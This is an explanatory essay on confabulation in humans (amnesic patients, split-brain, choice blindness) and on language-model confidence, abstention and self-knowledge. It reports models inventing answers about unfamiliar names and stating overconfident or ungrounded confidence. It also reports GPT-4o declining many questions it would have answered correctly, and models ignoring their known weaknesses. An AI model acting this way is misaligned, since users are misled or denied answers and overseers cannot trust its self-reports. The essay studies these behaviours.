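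The task identifies these patients well, but the evidence for the filter is less direct. Schnider infers the filter's timing from healthy people and calls his account of what goes wrong in patients hypothetical. Most of the evidence comes from his own group. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists rival explanations, including a failure to monitor what memory produces, which could be a slower and more deliberate check. Schnider replies that tasks that require people to deliberately work out where a memory came from activate a different part of the frontal lobe and do not predict who will confabulate in this way.

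### A false claim and a failed check

The philosopher William Hirstein divides confabulation into two stages. First the brain generates a false claim, and then a check that should have stopped it fails. Vuilleumier's explanation of denied paralysis has the same structure, combining a distorted impression of the arm with a failure to correct it.

An invented example shows why both stages matter. If g is the share of a person's ideas that are false and c is the share of false ideas that her check catches, the share that gets through is

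g × (1 − c)

Suppose that 10% of the ideas that come to a woman's mind about her day are false because they are out of date, and that she checks each idea before believing it and rejects 99% of the false ones. She believes one false idea for every thousand that come to mind. If illness makes half of her ideas false but doesn't affect her checking, she believes five per thousand. If her memory stays the same but she rejects only half of the false ideas, she believes 50 per thousand. A bad memory therefore does limited harm as long as the checking works, which would explain why many people with severe amnesia do not confabulate.

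The account also fits Henry, the man who said he had been married for four months. His damaged memory produced that claim. Most people would have withdrawn it when reminded that they had four children, but Henry kept it and said the children were adopted.

This account fits the psychiatrist less well, because her first stage may have been normal. A healthy teacher may wake on the first day of the holidays thinking she is late for school, then realise she isn't. If Schnider is right, the psychiatrist had the same kind of thought and lacked only the correction, so one fault was enough. His filter also acts on a memory before it becomes a claim, whereas Hirstein's check stops a claim that already exists.

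The two-stage account explains little until researchers measure the check separately from the process that produces the claim, because any false statement is in some sense a failure to check. Schnider's task does this for memories. It is harder to do for reasons, because an invented reason is usually plausible, and a check that rejects only implausible claims would accept it.

### The hand that chose a shovel

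The best-known invented reason came from a patient whose surgeons had treated his epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. In split-brain patients, the left hemisphere controls the right hand and usually speech, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed the patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, then asked him to choose a related picture with each hand. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

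They then asked him why. His talking left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it had no information about why the left hand chose a shovel. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he answered, "Oh, that's simple," and explained that the claw went with the chicken and that a shovel was needed to clean up after chickens.

The experimenters knew the real reason because they had chosen the pictures. If the right hemisphere had seen a vegetable garden, the left hand might have pointed to the same shovel, and the patient would presumably have given the same explanation. His report depended on what his left hemisphere could see (a claw, a chicken and a shovel), not on what had moved his hand, so it was ungrounded in the sense defined earlier, even though he gave it without hesitation.

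Gazzaniga attributes such answers to a "left hemisphere interpreter" that links incomplete information into a sensible story. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes a simpler test in which the left hemisphere saw a saucepan and then water, and could infer boiling water. The same ability that misleads the patient about his left hand is useful whenever the pieces of information do belong together.

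The separation between the hemispheres is less complete than this story suggests. *Visual integration across fixation* cites evidence that split-brain patients can report the presence and location of things anywhere they look, in words and with either hand. This does not undermine the shovel case, which requires only that the left hemisphere had not identified the snow scene. But the case involves only one man, who had undergone unusual surgery. To show that healthy people invent reasons in the same way, experimenters had to find causes of behaviour that their subjects would not notice.

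### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They thought that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like it. Many of people's theories about such causes come from their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just be repeating why people in general enjoy parties, after briefly checking that nobody he disliked was there.

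In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with four identical pairs of stockings, 52 shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked. The experimenters had found a similar effect with 378 people and four different nightgowns.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions, including one that asked them to name a detergent. Across eight pairs, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying their mother used Tide.

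People also reported influences that did not exist. Of those who read a passage from a novel that described a messy crib, 86% said the description had made the passage more moving. Readers whose copy left out the description found the passage just as moving.

Nisbett and Bellows tested the explanation most directly. Women read a long file about a job applicant, and the experimenters varied five things in it, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at an interview. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each of the five factors had affected each judgement. Other people, who had not seen the file, predicted how such factors would affect their own judgements. The table shows how closely the average reports and predictions matched each other and the actual effects.

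| Judgement | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers described the influences on their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other judgements, the readers agreed with the outsiders and were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's prediction. They argued that their subjects had not met this standard for privileged access.

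### Did the subjects have a fair chance?

Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong. But most of the influences they expected to work did not, and their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

A more serious difficulty is that individual students' reports were judged against an effect measured across groups. Since 10% of students gave the expected answer without having learned the relevant pair, about half of the 20% who gave it after learning the pair would probably have given it anyway. A student in that half who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right about the reason, and nobody could tell which students the pair had influenced.

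The job applicant experiment has a related weakness. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the experimenters could not measure how the spilled coffee affected any one reader's judgment. If it made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader reported this correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be zero. The averages would hide the readers' accuracy. The experiment also tested only five factors, so each correlation rests on five points. If we treat those factors as a sample of possible factors, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Psychologists who reanalysed the experiment concluded that it did contain evidence of access.

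*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading of the stocking case mistakes what introspection is about. Introspection might tell a shopper about her decision process, for example that she felt each pair in turn and the last seemed smoothest, but why it seemed smoothest is a question about the causes of that process. She saw only one arrangement, while the experimenters compared 52 choices, so she could have been aware of everything that passed through her mind without knowing that position mattered.

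This is a good reply to the claim that people know nothing about how they decide, but a weaker defense of the explanations people actually gave. Someone who does not know why a pair seemed best can say so, as people usually do when asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name. The shoppers instead gave a reason, and they rejected the right one when the interviewers suggested it.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

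Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to show that individual people were giving false reasons. *Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) includes the experiment, which they had published the year before. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the other woman instead.

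People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who showed any sign of noticing or mentioned a suspicion afterwards. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that other researchers have replicated the effect in many domains, including consumer and moral choices.

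People who missed the swap then explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although only the face he had rejected wore them. About 13% of the explanations after a swap mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so they could not have described the original reason. Another 11% fitted only the face originally chosen, as when a woman said "because she was smiling" while holding a picture of someone solemn. Most of the others, such as praise for a face's shape, were too general to match to one photograph.

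Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the explanations equally emotional, detailed and certain in both kinds of trial. Johansson suggests, as a radical reading, that even the explanations without a swap may be confabulations, and that the claim that a report is truthful needs defending. The similarity does not establish this, just as a convincing forged banknote shows that appearance is a poor test of forgery but does not show that most banknotes are forged. The 11% who described the face they had chosen are evidence that some people remember something about their original choice.

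Perhaps people noticed more swaps than they mentioned. After an earlier series of computer experiments, 85% of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed such a swap, which would have been an odd thing to say if they were hiding what they had seen. Many were surprised to learn that swaps had occurred. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they covertly detect swaps. If so, some process in the brain registers the mismatch without changing what the person says, as may happen in patients who deny a paralysis.

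An invented preference can also become partly real. In one of the computer experiments, 20 people rated the faces after each choice, including the swapped ones. In a later memory test, they identified their original choice in 92% of ordinary trials but in only 33% of trials where they had missed the swap. In the other 67%, they remembered choosing the face they had received. By then, someone who said "I preferred her" might have been honestly reporting a memory, although the experimenter's trick had created it.

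### Reading one's own mind as one reads others

People work out what someone else thinks from that person's words and actions, an ability psychologists call mindreading. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people know their own beliefs, decisions and reasons by applying the same ability to themselves. On this account, a woman who decides to leave a party learns of her decision by interpreting evidence, not by observing the decision directly. The evidence may include a feeling of boredom, a mental image of her bed, the words "time to go" in her head and the fact that she is looking for her coat.

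At its strongest, this theory still gives people some direct self-knowledge. Carruthers allows them direct awareness of their sensations and images, including the imagined sound of inner speech, and holds that they must interpret only their thoughts. They therefore have far more evidence about themselves than about anyone else, and will usually be right. The interpretation is fast and unconscious, so its result feels like something they simply found in their minds.

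The theory explains much of the evidence with a single ability. Readers of the job file and outsiders made the same mistakes because they interpreted similar evidence in the same way. The split-brain patient said "that's simple" because an explanation based on the claw and the shovel felt the same to him as knowing why he had pointed. People do not seem to notice when they are inventing reasons, though we might expect them to if they normally read their reasons directly and invented them only when that failed.

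The rival view is that people do have an inner monitor, but it detects only some of their mental states. A shopper might know from it that she is comparing the stockings by touch and has decided on the last pair, but not that their position affected how they felt. When a question is about something the monitor can't detect, she interprets herself, as Carruthers says. On this view, the experiments with stockings and swapped photographs show the monitor's limits.

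Both views can explain almost any result unless their defenders commit to predictions in advance. Those who believe in a monitor can attribute every error to its failure to reach the relevant state, while those who believe in interpretation can attribute every correct report to good private evidence. Both views predict confabulation, so confabulation alone cannot decide between them. It does show that a person can give a reason without having read it from the process that caused her choice, and without noticing the difference. This makes her sense of having looked inward weak evidence that she did.

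Fleming and Daw's second-order model of confidence combines elements of both views. As in Carruthers's theory, a person judges her own decision as she would judge someone else's, but the system that monitors her decisions has a private sample of evidence. Whether this counts as introspection depends on whether the sample reaches her only as a feeling she has to interpret.

### How well people know the weights behind their choices

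A fair test of whether people know their reasons would measure how each person chooses and then compare that person's report with an outsider's. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies that did this. Each person made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards, people rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

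The researchers estimated how much it had really mattered from the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each home the value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is how good the home is on an attribute and w is the weight the person puts on it. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the homes are otherwise equal, A is worth 0.415 and B is worth 0.405, so this person should narrowly prefer A. Someone who gives both attributes the same weight should clearly prefer B. After enough such choices, the researchers can work out which weights a person uses.

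They also tested for three shortcuts: using only one attribute, weighting several equally, and noting only which home is better on each attribute. Only 40% of people used the standard model, although earlier studies of this kind had assumed everyone did. In those studies, an accurate report of a shortcut would have looked like an error.

People described their weights well. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, with about 240 people in each. Roughly half of the people in the home studies had an easier task, because they used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People knew less about their shortcuts, with between 35% and 47% describing the whole combination correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

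The comparison with outsiders matters more for privileged access. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices one person had made in an earlier study, and paid the observer for estimating that person's weights accurately. The original participants were not paid for accuracy, but their correlations were still higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers' correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so they could infer a good deal from the choices, but less than the people who had made them could report.

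Nisbett and Wilson had expected people to be accurate when the influences on them were obvious and plausible, as the attributes in a table are. But they had also expected observers to be equally accurate, and these results count against that. The correlation would have surprised many experts too. When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' average prediction was 0.44, and nobody predicted more than 0.80.

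However, the conditions favoured accurate reports. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, although not that they would have to report it. Nisbett and Wilson had said that their own experiments did not rule out accurate reports from people alerted in this way. Few real choices are laid out in tables, and people might still fail to report an influence that nobody lists, such as a home's position on the screen.

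*Parental rights or parental wrongs* found less self-knowledge in school choice. Across seven attributes, the correlation between how important parents said an attribute was and the weight their choices revealed averaged only 0.39. In about 16% of 2,828 decisions, the weights parents stated would have led to a different choice from the weights they seemed to use. The 0.39 is not directly comparable with 0.80, because it comes from a harder test. Morris and colleagues compared attributes within each person, so people got some credit for knowing what most renters care about. The school study compared parents with one another on each attribute, and knowing what parents generally care about does not help with that.

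Participants' advantage over observers might come from private knowledge other than introspection. For example, a participant may know from past house-hunting that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the person they were judging in age and other characteristics also did no better than other observers.

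These results count against the strong claim that people explain their choices using only theories that anyone could apply. They don't refute Carruthers's weaker theory, which also predicts that people will do better than observers. A participant may have thought "not another tiny kitchen" many times during the task, and she can use those thoughts as evidence of how much weight she gave to kitchen size.

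Morris and colleagues propose going further by using subtle visual cues, which can change how much weight people put on an attribute in ways they would be unlikely to predict. If people's reports changed to match their new weights, general theories about choice could not easily explain the match, and the reports would pass the direct test of grounding. Carruthers could still ask whether the cue had also changed what people said to themselves while choosing. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to change the weights without changing any thought or feeling that people could use as a clue to those weights.

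## Asking a language model whether it knows the answer

Morris and colleagues proposed changing the weights behind a person's choices and checking whether the person's report changed too, but they had no way to do this. Researchers can run such experiments on language models because they can read and alter the numbers a model computes. The simplest self-report to study this way is a model's confidence that it has answered a factual question correctly. But researchers use "confidence" for at least four different quantities, and the same answer can score high on one and low on another.

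### Four measures of confidence

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has four numbered options, researchers can treat the probability of each number as the model's confidence in that option. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can, to some extent, distinguish the questions they answer correctly from those they get wrong.

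These probabilities are often too extreme. A model computes them from a raw score for each token, and dividing all the scores by a constant brings the probabilities closer together. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that the best constant for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 4.1. If one of four options has a raw probability of 99% and the other three share the rest equally, this correction lowers its probability to 57%.

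Token probabilities work less well for open questions, because a model can phrase the same answer in several ways. If it is equally likely to write "Paris" and "It's Paris", neither phrase has a probability above 50%, even if the model never names another city. Researchers can instead ask the question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they spread:

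H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers with a given meaning. H is 0.33 if nine out of ten answers agree, and 1.09 if the ten answers split four, three and three. Later methods also use information that the sampled answers leave out. Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»* describes one from the University of Miami, which checks whether the token probabilities stay stable under small changes and estimates how likely the model is to have other answers that were not sampled. The Miami team reports that it beat their earlier methods in 116 experiments.

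Researchers can also look for confidence in a model's activations. They record the activations while the model works through many questions, then fit a formula called a linear probe:

confidence = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Each h is one activation. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b so that the result predicts something they already know, such as whether each answer was right.

Finally, researchers can ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its own answer, and had it pick one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This is the only self-report among the four measures, and the only one chatbot users normally see.

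### Why the measures disagree

A model that has learned a false claim may give it a high probability and repeat it every time. Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers both measure how strongly a model favours an answer, so neither can detect this kind of error.

Token probabilities also depend on the answer options. Kumaran and colleagues used questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with four options that included "Golden Gate" and Linus Pauling. A model could rule out the first, and perhaps the second, without knowing anything about the award. It would then assign the right answer a high probability, but its answers might be different every time if someone asked the same question without options.

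A probe reflects whatever researchers trained it to predict, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the information. A model's stated confidence is part of its behaviour, but the model generates it like any other text and may have learned from human writing how confident people usually sound about that kind of question.

In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, the correlation between stated confidence and corrected token probability was only about 0.3 to 0.4. They fitted probes to Google's Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. The probes explained 58% of the variation in token probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence, and the two predictions were largely independent. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, probes explained almost none of the variation in either measure. Both measures therefore seem to draw on a richer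 internal state that forms as the model compares the options, and each captures only part of that state.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. On other subjects, it followed how strongly their answers concentrated on one option. If a user asked such a model about a subject unlike its training data, its stated confidence would mostly measure how consistently it chose the same answer, not whether that answer was correct. The user therefore couldn't rely on it to detect errors that the model makes consistently.

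### Familiar names and missing facts

A chatbot asked when a made-up basketball player was born may decline to answer or invent a date. Two groups of researchers have looked inside models to find out why they do one or the other.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and found that a pathway leading to "I don't know" is active by default. The model also has features, which are patterns of activations that stand for something recognisable. When features that respond to familiar names are active, they suppress this pathway, and the model answers.

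Lindsey and colleagues think this explains many invented answers. Suppose the training data mention a novelist in hundreds of festival programmes but never say where she was born. When someone asks about her birthplace, her familiar name suppresses the model's default of declining to answer. The model then names a plausible city, even though it never learned the right one.

Schnider proposes the opposite default for human memory, with his patients making confident mistakes because a signal is missing. Claude makes them because a signal is present when it shouldn't be.

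Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two small Gemma 2 models and a Llama model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is how active that feature is. Most of the a's are zero for any given text, which makes it easier to see what the others respond to.

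Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other across all four categories. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Such features separated known from unknown names best in the middle layers.

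To find out whether these features affect what the model writes, the researchers changed them. They added a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

x_new = x + αd

Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but strengthening the feature for known names made it invent an answer. On average, however, strengthening that feature reduced refusals only slightly, and all the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

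The features came from Gemma before it was trained as a chatbot, but they also controlled refusals in the chatbot version. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that training the model to decline questions it can't answer used an existing mechanism for recognising names. The feature for unknown names also weakened the part of the network that normally retrieves facts about a name, so it does more than change how the model words its answer.

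The model's refusal therefore depends on an internal state, since changing the state changes the refusal. But that state represents whether the name is familiar, which is only a cue to whether the model knows the answer. In the question "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", the state responds to the name before the model has read "born", so it cannot represent whether the model has stored his date of birth. People make a similar mistake when they take the ease of a judgement as a sign that it is right.

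### Handing a question to a teammate

Language models have learned from so much human writing about thoughts and feelings that they can produce convincing introspective language without introspecting. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore ignored models' self-reports. He borrowed methods from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can skip a difficult trial.

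In his Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is to get as many right as possible as a team. The model first sees how the teammate did on earlier questions. Suppose the model would get 50 out of 100 questions right and the teammate gets 60% right, whichever questions it receives. If the model couldn't predict its own errors at all, its best strategy would be to pass every question to the teammate, for a team score of 60. If it could predict them perfectly, it would pass only the 50 questions it would get wrong. The teammate would get 30 of those right, and the team would score 80.

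Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on two sets of questions, one scientific and one factual, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He first recorded each model's answers without the game. He then calculated how well a model's correctness on a question predicted its decision in the game to answer that question rather than delegate it, after removing the influence of features an outsider could see, such as the question's subject, length and type of answer. This correlation was often above zero, and higher in newer models, but never above 0.3. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how widely these were spread over the options. This spread predicted delegation somewhat better, with correlations up to nearly 0.5.

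Many models relied at least as much on how difficult a question looked, which often misled them. For example, several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the visible features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction.

The models also differed in how willing they were to delegate. OpenAI's models tended to answer for themselves, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate who had got every earlier question right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets of questions.

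A model that has some signal of its own confidence can still score low in this game, either because the signal is poor or because the model does not use it. The first test was also an imperfect measure of what the models knew during the game, since when they chose to answer, they gave a different answer from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has already answered. The prompt says that its answer was wrong and asks for a different one, but doesn't show the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Since a change of wording can alter a model's answer anyway, Ackerman also used a neutral prompt, which said that the answer had been lost in transmission. His score is

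(change rate in the game − change rate with the neutral prompt) / (1 − change rate with the neutral prompt)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, it scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

A model could also change its answers by guessing or picking something implausible, but then it should rarely choose the option it had previously ranked second. Most of the models that Ackerman could examine in detail mainly chose that option. Some also spread their probabilities more widely than before, so they might just have become noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that none of these explanations covered.

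Ackerman takes this as evidence that these models can anticipate their own answers. A simpler possibility is that being told "your answer was incorrect" makes whichever answer is currently most likely less likely, so the model picks the second most likely one. The model would then make the same choices without representing what it would have said. In the Delegate Game, by contrast, the model has to turn uncertainty about an answer into a different kind of decision. Cacioli lists Ackerman's paper as published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

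### Declining to answer

Kumaran and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, went further by changing a model's internal confidence. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each and four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B). They first measured each model's confidence when it had to choose an answer. Then they let the models abstain and warned them that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

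GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, and got 69.1% right of those it answered. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question, its content, or how easily a search could find relevant information. The researchers modelled the probability of abstaining with a curve that falls as confidence rises:

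P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(4.87 × (C − 0.77)))

Confidence (C) is the corrected token probability of the answer GPT-4o chose earlier. At a confidence of 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The curve gives a 79% chance of abstaining at 50% confidence and 29% at 95% confidence.

GPT-4o did not use its confidence well when deciding which questions to decline. If it would otherwise have repeated its first answers, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. Yet its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an area of 0.90 under the type-2 curve. Accepting only its most confident answers could have given much higher accuracy than letting GPT-4o choose which questions to answer. The warning had encouraged caution, but that explains how often the model abstained better than it explains why the model declined so many questions it would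 probably have got right.

The most important experiment used 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without. The researchers subtracted Gemma's average activations on the unconfident questions from its average activations on the confident ones. Adding the difference to Gemma's activations while it worked on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting the difference should make it less confident.

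Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% when the researchers suppressed its confidence most strongly, and 7.0% when they boosted it most strongly. These interventions changed the activations by at most 6% of their usual size, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had used changes about twice the size of the activations. Boosting confidence made Gemma answer more often but not more accurately. The accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 59.2% under the strongest suppression to 53.7% under the strongest boost.

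This is good evidence that an internal state controls whether Gemma answers, but it is less certain that this state is an estimate of being right. The researchers defined a confident trial by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Their pattern may therefore contain a readiness to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, and changing that readiness would change how often the model abstains. Their analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision, but it defined the probability shift by the same gap.

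Gemma's activations also contained little information about whether its answers were right. A probe trained on them separated right from wrong answers with an area under the curve of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the token probabilities. The model might therefore act consistently on its confidence and still often answer when it should abstain.

In the last part of the study, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, and the researchers tested 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. A model may therefore use its confidence to decide whether to answer but still not follow instructions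 about how to use it.

Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probability did, but it helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. Kumaran and colleagues, who include Nathaniel Daw, connect this with Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which a monitor has its own sample of evidence. The finding fits that model but, as they acknowledge, doesn't establish it. The additional signal in stated confidence could be poor, such as a habit of sounding cautious about certain questions, and still affect both the confidence a language model reports and its decision to abstain.

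### Benchmarks from 2026

The Delegate Game and the abstention study used models that are now one or two generations old. Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, from April 2026, includes newer ones. It puts 524 questions to each of 20 models. In five of its six tasks, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then has to keep or withdraw the answer and decide whether to bet on it. The main score is

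share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores +40 percentage points. A model that keeps or withdraws every answer scores 0. The table shows some of Cacioli's results, with each model's accuracy rank among 19 models.

| Model | Rank for accuracy | Average withdrawal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | +39.4 |
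| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | +31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | +27.9 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | +14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers. The twentieth model, DeepSeek R1, got every question right in four tasks but withdrew more than 90% of its answers. On six especially misleading questions, 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on all of them.

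The correlation between accuracy and monitoring across models was 0.16, which suggests that the two are nearly unrelated, although Cacioli describes their rankings as largely inverted. The scores for the best models also depend on very few mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 scored +93 on a task where it got only two of 88 questions wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made just one mistake on each of two tasks. Cacioli gave each question to each model only once, and moving his cut-offs by five points would change how he classifies about half of the models.

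In the sixth task, a model chooses in advance whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A correct direct answer earns full credit, a correct answer with a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter, so a model should answer directly whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time. Both scored above 80%, and they would rarely have gained from asking for a hint. Cacioli nevertheless interprets their choices as a failure to act on their ability to monitor themselves.

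Cacioli is an independent researcher who registered five of the tasks in advance but mentions no peer review. The battery is useful evidence that some models keep nearly every answer while others withdraw answers selectively, but it is a weak basis for ranking the models.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) examines whether models use what they know about their weaknesses. Wang is an independent researcher, and the paper is labeled as under review. It covers 16 models, most of them with open weights, and the only leading proprietary model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, Wang asked each model how likely it was to succeed at tasks that combine two subjects. Across 112 tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%.

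The main experiment used 597 constructed tasks in which a model could go ahead, use a tool or pass part of the work to someone else. Wang first identified the subjects in which each model was weak. He then counted how often it went ahead in one of those subjects and got the answer wrong. This happened 60.0% of the time at first. The rate stayed about the same, at 60.5%, when Wang told the models their own scores. It fell to 51.4% when he also told them how to act on the scores, and to 14.3% when an outside program used the scores to decide which tasks they could attempt.

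Wang concludes that models need outside control more than they need better self-knowledge. The paper reports in most places that having a program take tasks away from the model reduced confident failures by 76%, but one table gives 62%. The reduction is partly a result of the design, because a model cannot fail a task it is not allowed to do. The model would have done nearly 39% of the removed tasks correctly. The overall success rate is a better measure, and it improved much less, from 37.3% to 47.5%, assuming whoever took over the removed tasks was right half the time.

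The finding that scores alone did not help is more informative. A person who learns that she is bad at geography may start to check her answers, but these models received equivalent information and behaved as before. Wang also cites work by Barkan and colleagues, who found models systematically overconfident when predicting their success at software tasks. If an AI agent works through many steps before anyone checks the result, a poor forecast at the start can waste all of that work.

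Benchmarks with "metacognition" in their descriptions do not all test the same thing. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a 200-question monitoring task, where a model counts as monitoring itself poorly if it solves a problem but misidentifies the relevant conditions. But someone else could identify those conditions by studying the problem, so a good score would not show that the model had information about its own thinking.

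### How length and wording affect users

A well-founded confidence signal helps users only if the answer conveys it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Readers generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although these were no more likely to be right.

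Length seems to raise readers' confidence in an answer, much as larger type raises people's confidence that they will remember a word. A long explanation looks like the result of knowledge and effort, and among human writers it often is. A language model can produce three paragraphs as easily as one sentence, whether or not it has any facts to include. If the model invented the novelist's birthplace, adding a description of her childhood there makes the claim more convincing without giving the reader any new evidence.

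In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what models know and what people think the models know. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding the same warning to every answer might narrow the calibration gap by making people more cautious, but it could not narrow the discrimination gap, because it would not help them tell which answers to doubt.

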